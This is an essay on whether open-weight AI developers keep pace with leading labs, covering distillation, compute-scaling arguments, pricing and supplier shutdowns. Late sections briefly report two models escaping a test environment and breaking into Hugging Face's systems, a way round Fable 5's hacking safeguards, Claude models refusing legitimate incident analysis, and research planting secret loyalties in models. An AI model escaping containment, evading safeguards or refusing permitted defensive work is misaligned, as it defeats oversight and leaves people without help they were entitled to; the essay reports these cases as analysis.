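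Many followers have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at more than ten times that of two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. But followers clearly use their chips efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2. OpenAI's GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150.0 after about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations, or eleven times as many, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

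Developers behind the leaders catch up partly through their own research. DeepSeek developed more efficient ways to handle a model's memory and train it to reason, and a shortage of chips gives companies a strong reason to look for such savings. But inventing methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test whether an idea still works at scale. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they can't simply copy the leaders' results. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably innovate faster, and notes that OpenAI and Google produced the most important advances, including reasoning models and the basic design of today's language models.

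Published methods let followers skip some of the work of developing their own. They also help leaders, since Google and DeepSeek can read each other's papers. Publication narrows the gap only when followers learn more from leaders than leaders learn from them. If both save the same proportion of their costs, a tenfold difference in computing power remains tenfold.

Followers may not need a published paper to catch up. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others are willing to spend money trying it, and they can learn a good deal by examining the product. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with only a rough description of how it worked. A small academic team built a similar system within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. It scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90 per cent for AlphaFold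 2. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1.

Employees carry knowledge with them when they change companies. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral, for instance. Epoch observes that researchers also move from followers to leaders, and that the leaders pay much better. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Nobody has measured how much know-how these moves transfer, but the pay gap makes it doubtful that they help followers more than leaders.

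Released weights can help the best followers catch up only if they are better than the models those followers already have. OpenAI's largest open-weight model of August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index. Alibaba had released an open-weight model that scored 145.8 less than two weeks earlier, and OpenAI released its closed GPT-5, which scored 150.0, two days after gpt-oss-120b. Developers could still learn from how OpenAI had built gpt-oss-120b, but its release did little to close the gap between the leaders and their best followers.

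### Distillation and Anthropic's allegations

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, helps followers more than leaders because a stronger model usually gains less from a weaker one's answers. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on answers from its Claude models. It alleged that MiniMax alone had collected answers from at least 10 million exchanges.

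Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax would have obtained about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from the exchanges, assuming around 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek had used about 4 billion to successfully distill R1 into smaller models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thinks a collection of the size alleged could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

Epoch tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. It bases this on a few imperfect comparisons. In one, Olmo 3, an academic open model, outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training data, partly because of distillation.

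Distillation also has limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models of different sizes, the largest scored 62 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and the smallest 34 per cent, while R1 scored 72 per cent. Distillation cannot replace the long trial-and-error training that teaches a model to reason in new situations. A follower can also copy only what appears in the leading model's answers. If a closed model refuses to help with hacking, a follower can learn little about hacking from it, which might partly explain K3's weak results on the hardest attacks.

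Anthropic's allegations need some caution because it competes with the companies it accused, wants the government to act against industrial-scale distillation, and is the only party with full records of how its customers used Claude. Outsiders have tried to check such claims by looking for telltale words that one model seems to have picked up from another. Judging by these words, DeepSeek appears to have switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but people have made similar suggestions about Anthropic and DeepSeek's models. Another check is to look for a sudden acceleration in progress. The blogger scaling01 found that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on one index since about August to October 2025, but did not consider this a good estimate of when large-scale distillation began. Distillation very probably happens and helps, but how much it contributes to the followers'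 progress is unknown.

### If the leaders published nothing

Supporters of diffusion want to know how much further behind followers would be if the leaders kept all their research secret. Researchers can't determine this from existing data, because every follower has had published papers, released weights, and access to the leaders' models and former employees at the same time, and there is no comparable group that went without one of these.

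The leaders have already become more secretive in some respects. Among models released in late 2025, Epoch AI could estimate the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but it gives no figure for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2. Leaders also withhold some of their strongest models from the public. Yet the lag on Epoch's index has grown only from three months to four, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on what leaders disclose.

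Publication may still matter despite that, because followers could have made up for the loss of the leaders' papers in other ways. They may have learned through distillation what they used to learn from papers, and every other follower can use DeepSeek's published methods. Secrecy could also take longer than a year or two to have an effect.

The developers of AlphaFold 2 and o1 disclosed little of their methods, but others came close within about four to seven months, which is similar to the lag today. This suggests that if the leaders stopped publishing now, followers would fall further behind by months, probably not years. This is only a guess from two cases, and in both, followers could draw on decades of earlier open research. If Google had not published the basic design of modern language models in 2017, the lag might well have been years.

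If a leader also kept its models entirely to itself, other developers could no longer distill them or study the product. Epoch expects this would make keeping up harder, and notes that the growing use of AI for AI research could widen the gap too. Whether followers would then fall further behind depends more on computing power than on papers.

Diffusion brings followers close to the leaders, but much of it happens without the leaders' consent, so followers may get close even if the leaders share little. This weakens both the case for urging the leaders to publish more and the hope that secrecy would keep dangerous capabilities in a few hands for long.

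### Who supplies the open models

Open weights restrain the leaders less if only a few companies supply them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Some of the researchers work for Hugging Face, which gave the team access to its records. They often counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses.

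They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.2 for five suppliers with equal shares (5 × 0.2²). If one supplier has 60 per cent of the market and four have 10 per cent each, it is 0.4.

Model downloads were most concentrated before late 2022, with Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounting for 40 to 60 per cent. Concentration fell sharply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that hobbyists could adapt, and developers outside the top twenty eventually accounted for more than half of downloads. By then, many people were downloading models from groups that compress or adapt other developers' work.

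Small developers have made the supply of models more varied, but they rarely train powerful models from scratch. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team accounted for 14.2 percentage points of the Chinese share, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that these two could be the start of a new consolidation. They also found that developers disclose less than they used to. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. As a result, researchers can run more models than before but learn less about how to build one.

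In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, were all open-weight and Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models in the top ten for August, seven of them Chinese. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter an unreliable measure of the whole market because people use it for models they cannot easily get elsewhere. Most Claude users, for example, never go through it.

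Five competing companies are far from a monopoly, and customers can move between them, but all five answer to one government and any of them could stop releasing its best work. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its strongest models closed since mid-2024. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Meta's chief executive called open-source AI "the path forward" in July 2024, but within two years the company was preparing closed models. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which gave users a strong American alternative to the Chinese models for as long as Meta keeps updating it.

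## Whether greater computing power keeps the leaders ahead

Even if every developer knew every method, those with the most chips could still train the largest models. Whether followers can stay close therefore depends on how much extra computing power helps, and on whether that benefit shrinks as the leaders spend more.

### Equal algorithms, unequal chips

Bostrom argued in a 2017 paper that if all developers have the same algorithms or source code, they will differ mainly in how much computing power and data they can get. Anyone with money can buy computing power, many countries already have some, and governments can control it to a degree. A small laboratory might, however, make a breakthrough in algorithms by luck and keep it secret. Bostrom thought a single company was more likely to make a decisive discovery than to acquire most of the world's chips.

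Openness would therefore tie influence over advanced AI more closely to the wealth and power that people already have. Bostrom noted that some people might prefer this, because existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens would have more influence than whichever group happened to be good at AI. But openness would weaken existing powers if everyone was held back by one missing idea rather than a shortage of chips. He could not tell which would be the bottleneck, so he called the overall effect ambiguous.

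Scott Alexander's early fears about openness rested on a guess about whether greater computing power would keep the leaders ahead. In a 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex, he told a story about people who want to stop any one country from monopolizing the atomic bomb. Their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, they post the instructions to every household, and within a week the world blows up. The story assumes that would-be bomb makers lack only the instructions. Alexander thought AI might be like that. Once researchers had found a few basic principles, he suggested, reaching human intelligence and beyond might just be a matter of simulating more neurons.

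Hibbard replied a few months later in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it, which would also make secret projects easier for governments to find. He thought those institutions would then pull further ahead, because a more intelligent system earns more money, which buys more intelligence. Hibbard still wanted open-source AI so that the public could oversee the few dominant systems, but he did not expect it to produce many equal ones.

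Alexander now accepts that computing power matters more than he had assumed. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he and other critics of OpenAI's plan "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could be their own frontier laboratory. He finds the current situation less frightening because people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it.

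That is a little too strong, since people can adapt a downloaded model even if they can't train its successor. The cost of computing has greatly reduced the number of people who could play Dr. Amoral, but it has not stopped a careless developer that owns a large data centre, the case that worried Sutskever. Alexander's reassurance also weakens the argument for diffusion, because people who can't improve on a model are less dangerous but also less able to challenge whoever can.

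### How much of the leaders' performance comes from computing power

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much computing power matters. Using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability, from the computation used to train it, its release date and its developer. The release date stood in for methods that the whole field learns over time, and the developer for private know-how.

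Scores here are expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On this scale, a tenfold increase in training computation raised a model's score by 0.79. The best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent, a gain of about 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training computation, which by itself would have raised the score by 2.9. Shared methods added 0.7 and private know-how 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which reduced the gain by 1.3.

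Methods matter much more for smaller models. The computation needed to score 15 per cent on the test fell fiftyfold during the period among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Followers can therefore match the leaders' older results with much less computation, while the leaders reach new levels mainly by using more. Moonshot's efficient training of Kimi K2.5 fits this pattern.

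Private know-how helps some developers use computation more efficiently, but the size of the advantage varies widely. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times. But even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. If developers can't reliably repeat their own best results, their know-how is probably a less dependable advantage than their chips.

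These findings have two weaknesses. Developers of large closed models rarely disclose how much computation they use, so Mertens and colleagues relied on one website's estimates, although leaving those models out did not change the main result. They also excluded reasoning models because they had no data on how much computation these models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models, computing power explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than anything else. Much of the leaders' recent progress has come from reasoning models, so the 2026 figure could be lower.

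### Why a growing lead in chips may buy less and less

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year as chips and methods improve. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of these savings. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance. The performance effect gives every developer, including the leaders, more performance for the same money. By the time a small company can afford to match last year's best model, the leader has used the same improvements to build a better one.

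Pilz and colleagues therefore expected the leaders to keep reaching new capabilities first, unless performance reached a ceiling. Handwritten digit recognition reached such a ceiling after programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending barely improved it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage could fade in a similar way for AI in general, because each further improvement costs more than the last. "Meek" models are those trained or run on a small budget.

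Their argument uses a quantity called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Loss falls as effective compute rises, where effective compute is the computation spent on training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If *C* is effective compute, then

loss = *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *A* and α are positive constants. (There is also a minimum loss that no model can get below, but it is the same for everyone and cancels out of the comparison.) Gundlach and colleagues use an α of 0.155, which means that ten times the effective compute reduces loss by about 30 per cent.

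Now compare a follower whose budget never changes with a leader that spends more every year. Both start with effective compute *C*₀. Cheaper chips and better methods multiply both developers' effective compute by *s* each year, and the leader's rising spending multiplies its own by a further *g*. After *t* years the follower has *C*₀ × *s*^*t* and the leader has *C*₀ × (*sg*)^*t*, so the gap between their losses is

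*A* × (*C*₀ × *s*^*t*)^(−α) − *A* × (*C*₀ × (*sg*)^*t*)^(−α)

Suppose both start with a loss of 1, shared progress multiplies effective compute by 4 each year, the leader's extra spending multiplies it by another 3, and α is 0.154. The gap becomes 4^(−0.154*t*) − 12^(−0.154*t*), which gives these results:

| Year | Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
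|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The numbers are illustrative, though the growth rates are close to those that Gundlach and colleagues use. The gap peaks at about 0.21 between years 3 and 4. By year 10 the leader has 59,049 times as much computing power as the follower, but the gap has halved. The leader has so little loss left to remove that even enormous spending hardly helps, while the follower still gains a lot from cheaper chips and better methods.

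The gap peaks when the follower's loss starts to fall as fast as the leader's. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the date:

*t* = ln(ln(*sg*) / ln(*s*)) / (α × ln(*g*))

The gap peaks after just under three and a half years. This time depends heavily on α but not on the size of the original budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that an older estimate of α, 0.057, would delay the peak to about ten years. The prediction that the gap will rise and then fall is therefore more reliable than any estimate of when it will peak.

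The follower can also fall further behind in time while the gap in loss shrinks. In the example, it needs about nine years to reach the loss that the leader reached in five, and about 18 years to reach the loss that the leader reached in 10, so the lag grows from about four years to eight. If a developer can do something decisive with a lead of several years, knowing that the lead will eventually matter less would not stop it.

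Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the leaders are far ahead a "governance window". Regulators have fewer companies to watch, and trusted developers have time to learn how to make powerful models safe. But it also lets small groups accumulate power. If a leader could use a temporary advantage to seize chips, markets or a government, as Forethought fears, rivals that caught up ten years later would be too late to stop it.

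### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Loss is useful here only if it tracks the abilities people care about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel partly by the same researchers, shows that the gap can close on one measure of ability while growing for ever on another.

Some measures rise smoothly with effective compute and never fall. If such a measure has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on a test, both developers eventually get close to it and the gap between them closes. If the measure has no maximum but grows in a sufficiently regular way, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute.

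The example above shows why log log *C* is the dividing line. After *t* years, the logarithm of the leader's effective compute is *t* × ln(12) + ln(*C*₀), and the follower's is *t* × ln(4) + ln(*C*₀). The difference is *t* × ln(3), so the leader's advantage grows every year in any ability that rises in step with the logarithm of compute. The gap in log log *C* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities. That ratio approaches ln(12) / ln(4), or about 1.79, so the gap approaches ln(1.79), or about 0.58. The leader and follower therefore converge on a measure if and only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*.

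Log log *C* grows very slowly. A developer that went from 10^24 calculations to 10^48 would raise it by only 0.69. Almost any useful ability without a ceiling will grow faster than that, so in practice what matters is whether the ability has a ceiling.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the AI's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. Since success rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, she will see less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second wants to give the AI the longest task it can finish with tolerable reliability. Tasks can always get longer, so he will keep benefiting from the leaders' larger models.

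Two AIs that perform almost equally well on short tasks can differ greatly in the length of task they can finish. If a task consists of *n* independent steps and an AI gets each one wrong with probability ε, it completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^*n*, so the longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.693 / ε steps. If a follower gets 1 per cent of steps wrong and a leader gets 0.1 per cent wrong, the follower completes a five-step task 95.1 per cent of the time and the leader 99.5 per cent. But the longest task the follower can finish half the time has about 69 steps, compared with 693 for the leader.

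If both AIs then cut their errors tenfold, the difference between them on the five-step task shrinks from 4.4 percentage points to less than half a point. But the follower's longest task is now 693 steps and the leader's is 6,931, so that difference grows from 624 steps to more than 6,000. Whether the gap between the same two AIs shrinks or grows therefore depends on how it is measured.

In real tasks, steps are rarely independent, and a good AI may notice and correct its mistakes. But METR's measurements of task length do rise roughly exponentially, and Fogelson and colleagues used them to project both kinds of gap to 2040. The gap in task length kept growing, while the gap in the chance of completing a task of fixed length (four minutes, one hour or four hours) rose and then fell. They describe the projection as stylized, not as a forecast.

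The leaders' advantage lasts even longer when AI systems compete with each other. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program is no more useful against a human, but it still beats weaker programs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that small differences in loss may matter a lot when opponents look for each other's weaknesses, and Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as examples where a slight advantage can bring most of the reward.

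The result is therefore more reassuring for customers than for people who fear a takeover. Followers will probably get good enough to summarize documents, answer medical questions or write ordinary software, and customers who need only that can stop paying a leader. But hacking an army's systems before it can repair them, or designing weapons that no rival can match, requires being better than the opponent. The leaders may keep their advantage there for as long as they outspend everyone else.

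Some dangerous abilities, however, have a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues note that once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, further improvement may matter much less than having that ability at all. Cheap models would eventually reach that point too. Diffusion could then spread this danger widely while leaving the leaders ahead in the contests that decide who holds power.

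### Followers that also spend more

The least realistic part of the "meek models" argument is its assumption of a fixed budget. That assumption fits an academic laboratory or a hobbyist fairly well, but companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba raise their spending too.

If the follower in the example doubled its spending every year, its effective compute would grow eightfold a year against the leader's twelvefold. The gap in loss would peak at about 0.07 instead of 0.21. The lag would still grow, but only by about ten weeks a year. If the follower matched the leader's growth rate with a tenth of its computing power, the lag would stay at about 11 months.

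The lag of open-weight models behind the leaders has been fairly steady since 2024. Under the formula, a follower with a fixed budget would have seen its lag grow by more than nine months every year. The best followers must therefore have increased their effective compute almost as fast as the leaders, or made up the difference by distilling the leaders' models and copying their methods. In either case, the steady lag depends on things that could change, such as investors' willingness to pay, access to chips and access to the leaders' models.

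The leaders may also be unable to keep raising their spending so quickly. Investment in AI computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues, who doubted that exponential growth could last for long. Fogelson and colleagues point out that spending can keep growing only if revenue does, and that the gap in computing power might shrink if revenue stops growing. Mertens and colleagues think slower growth in computing power would probably slow progress at the frontier, because the leaders would have to rely more on better methods. Followers would then find it easier to catch up. Open-weight models can also restrain the leaders indirectly in this way, because cheap alternatives limit what the leaders can charge and so how much they can spend on data centres.

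### The computing power needed to run a model

People who download a model still need chips to run it. Gundlach and colleagues considered a user with a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens. They used a cautious estimate that the price of running a model of a given ability falls ninefold each year. If so, the user can run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Efficient training uses computation in proportion to the square of a model's size, so this is equivalent to gaining access to 81 times as much training computation, before counting any improvement in training methods. The user can soon run the best model available and then gains nothing more from falling prices.

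Users with small budgets should therefore catch up much faster than developers with small budgets, as long as someone gives them models to run. The evidence only partly supports this. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens with the best models at any price, the gap in scores had narrowed sharply. When they grouped models by size, as a rough substitute for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing. They called the data inconclusive.

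Leaders can still run many more copies of the same model, as Forethought warned, and Pilz and colleagues add that they can run them faster. Computing power can also improve the answers, because a model that makes several attempts at a problem and checks them does better than one that makes a single attempt. On a test with a maximum score, extra attempts eventually stop helping. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when a leader uses its extra computing power to do more tasks, with the same effort on each. For example, a company with a thousand times as many chips could review a thousand times as much code for flaws, even if its model were no better than anyone else's.

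### Discoveries that the leaders keep to themselves

The derivation also assumes that both developers benefit equally from better methods. Pilz and colleagues doubted this in 2023, pointing out that OpenAI had described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 four years later. Leaders can hire more researchers, and some design their own chips, which gives them cheaper computation than they offer to customers. Even published methods may help the leaders more, since some recent improvements work best in very large models.

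AI that does AI research could make the gap between leaders and followers much larger. A leader with more chips could run more automated researchers and more experiments, so its computing power would produce better methods as well as bigger models. If the leader kept its discoveries secret, a follower's progress would depend on leaks, published research and the work of its own smaller team.

In the example, suppose shared progress slows so that the follower's effective compute only doubles each year, while the leader's still grows twelvefold because private discoveries make up the loss. The gap now peaks at about 0.44 between years 4 and 5, twice as high as before, and is still 0.32 in year 10. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the gap will eventually close on any measure with a ceiling, as long as shared progress does not stop altogether. They also warn that this may take a long time, and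 that the leader's dominance could look permanent until then.

Sharing research would help most in this case, because the follower's slow progress comes from secrecy as well as from a shortage of chips.

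## When a close follower limits a leader's power

A close follower limits a leader's power when it lets somebody refuse the leader, as when a customer moves to a rival or a government keeps working after a supplier cuts it off. Otherwise, a developer can stay only a few months behind the leaders and still have no influence over what they do. How much a follower limits the leader depends on who has the second-best model, what hardware they can run it on and how quickly they need to act.

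### Prices and the freedom to leave

In economics, the theory of contestable markets explains how a company with no competitors can still face competitive pressure. Suppose only one airline flies between two towns. If another airline could move a plane onto the route tomorrow, undercut the fares and leave without losing money, the first airline has a reason to keep its fares low. The threat is much weaker if entering the market involves sunk costs, which a newcomer cannot recover when it leaves.

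In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson applies the theory loosely to AI. He concedes that training a leading model involves huge sunk costs, but thinks open-weight models still provide the threat of competition. If the leading developers raised their prices fivefold overnight, he expects that a huge number of customers would switch to open models, especially for easier work.

Open weights let a company sell access to a model without paying the sunk cost of training it, which the developer has already paid. A company that wants to sell access to a DeepSeek model can download the weights, rent chips, and stop renting them if the business fails. More than 40 companies sell one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, and competition between them helps keep its price down, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. The market for running open models is therefore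 fairly close to contestable, although the market for training them is not.

Open-weight developers face this limit too. DeepSeek significantly raised the prices of its latest flagship models in mid-August 2026, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* in Global Times, a Chinese state-run outlet. A developer that publishes its weights can't raise its prices very far, because other companies can sell the same model for less.

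Open models are much cheaper than closed ones. In October 2026 DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents for a million input tokens, or about 750,000 English words, according to Dong-A Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. From 5 to 11 October, Chinese providers received about 48 per cent of requests on OpenRouter, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 per cent. Dong-A Ilbo also reports that American companies have responded with cheaper models of their own.

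The customers who spend the most have mostly stayed with the leaders. Vercel, a cloud company for software developers, runs a service similar to OpenRouter. In August 2026 open-weight models processed 56 per cent of the service's tokens, up from 13 per cent in April, but accounted for only 14 per cent of spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Customers were paying about eight times as much per token for closed models ((86 ÷ 44) ÷ (14 ÷ 56) ≈ 7.8). Anthropic alone received 64 per cent of all spending, and its share has been at least 61 per cent every month since December.

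Many customers who wanted to save money did so without leaving Anthropic. Nine in ten teams that had been using its Fable 5 model used it less in August. More of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5 than to other models, and Opus 5 costs about half as much as Fable 5. Anthropic may have set that lower price partly because of its rivals, but the figures cannot show this.

Large companies' use of AI models appears even more concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that three providers handle about 88 per cent of American businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), which cites the estimate, argues that this gives the three providers substantial power over prices and terms. Its author works for Reflection, an open-weight developer that would gain if businesses switched.

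Alderson compares open-weight models to generic medicines. Once a drug has a generic version, its original manufacturer lowers the price and relies on newer drugs for its profits. OpenAI's sales fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet two days after it arrived on Vercel's service, it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. Open weights seem to hold down the price of abilities that followers have matched, but to affect the price of the newest ones much less.

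Some customers also find it hard to leave. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* quotes a warning that British firms face incompatible systems, accumulated technical problems and high fees for moving their data elsewhere. Large suppliers make legally binding promises about reliability and confidentiality that a small company hosting an open model may not offer. A business can make switching easier by testing an open model before it needs one, but the time and money this takes look wasted until it has to switch.

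### When a supplier withdraws or refuses access

Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, and the company decided it had to switch both models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case and could elicit similar abilities from models the government had not restricted, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

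Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with it on standards for future models. Mythos 5 became available again only to vetted American organizations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Switching to OpenAI would not have let customers avoid government restrictions, because OpenAI, at the administration's request, first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners that officials had approved.

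*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, describes the shutdown as the arrival of a "kill switch" that Europeans had often discussed. It also mentions two earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under US sanctions since 2025, can no longer use American digital services. The British government began to study how losing the best models would harm the country, according to a Financial Times story summarized in Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026).

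A court that ran an open model on its own computers could keep using it whatever Washington ordered. Judge Guillou could use it to search case files, for example, or translate witness statements. An open model would have added less in June, because Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 was still available and probably good enough for most of the same work. An open model would matter far more if a government cut off access to every model from its country's suppliers.

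Even then, customers would need to have prepared. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that European businesses had no ready alternative. Birchall also cites research in which 43 per cent of organizations said cost and performance outweighed their concerns about sovereignty. A government has less to gain by threatening to cut off foreign customers if it knows they can carry on without its companies' models. In June 2026 few customers could have convinced a government that they could.

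Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a case in which an open model proved more useful than a supplier's models, which often refused to help. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. It then worked out how the break-in had happened with help from a version of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed.

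Hugging Face could therefore investigate one leading developer's models after models from another leading developer had refused to help. This is good evidence that a somewhat weaker model can help outsiders hold a leader to account. But it is only one case, and Hugging Face has engineers who know how to run such models. A local newspaper or a small court might not have been able to run one.

A supplier can also make a model worse without telling anyone. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, and says Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Downloaded weights stay the same unless the user changes them, so a court's expert could repeat a test on the same model a year later. A newspaper could also use downloaded weights to search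 documents leaked from an AI company without sending them to that company's servers.

The same independence can help a government escape limits that a company has set. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI "for any lawful purpose". A refusal like Anthropic's constrains the military less if it can download a model that is nearly as good and run it without permission. An open model would then weaken a check on the state as well as the company, and people who mainly fear governments have good reason to see that as a loss.

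### What universities can add

Universities are unlikely to take many customers from OpenAI or stop a coup. But they can test what companies claim about their models, explain the results to courts and legislators, and train people who might later work for a regulator. To do this, they need access to the models and enough computing power to study them.

Konwinski writes that universities are "essentially unable" to access state-of-the-art systems. He gives no figures, and the claim is too strong for models sold to the public, because a professor can pay to use Claude. But most independent researchers can't look inside such a model or reproduce its developer's safety tests, which is the World Economic Forum article's complaint. Outside researchers can't use models that a company keeps for its own staff at all.

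By a rough calculation, a university that set aside 1,000 chips, a large number by academic standards, would need about five and a half months to repeat Kimi K2.5's final training run and more than five years to repeat GPT-5's. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. It also relies on Epoch AI's estimates of about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations for Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Neither estimate includes the experiments that a developer runs first.

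Academics can do valuable research on open-weight models without repeating the original training. They can trace how a model reaches an answer, or train a copy to have a secret loyalty and see whether colleagues can find it. They would still need permission or a court order to examine a closed model, but practice on open ones would help them know which tests to ask for and tell when a company's answers are evasive.

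It is also hard to keep such people outside the companies. The French council says France offers very few opportunities to design or evaluate frontier models and is falling behind in the competition for talent. Konwinski worries that the best scientists may be able to do frontier research only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. Researchers who hope for a job at one of these laboratories, or rely on it for access, also have a reason to soften their criticism of it. As a remedy, Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons shared by academia and industry.

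Even a well-equipped university cannot force a company to change its behavior. Its findings matter when a regulator, a judge or the public acts on them, so academic scrutiny helps most in countries where those institutions already work.

### Who owns the chips

In July, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that harmless open models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". He returned to the subject in August, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that he ever said it.

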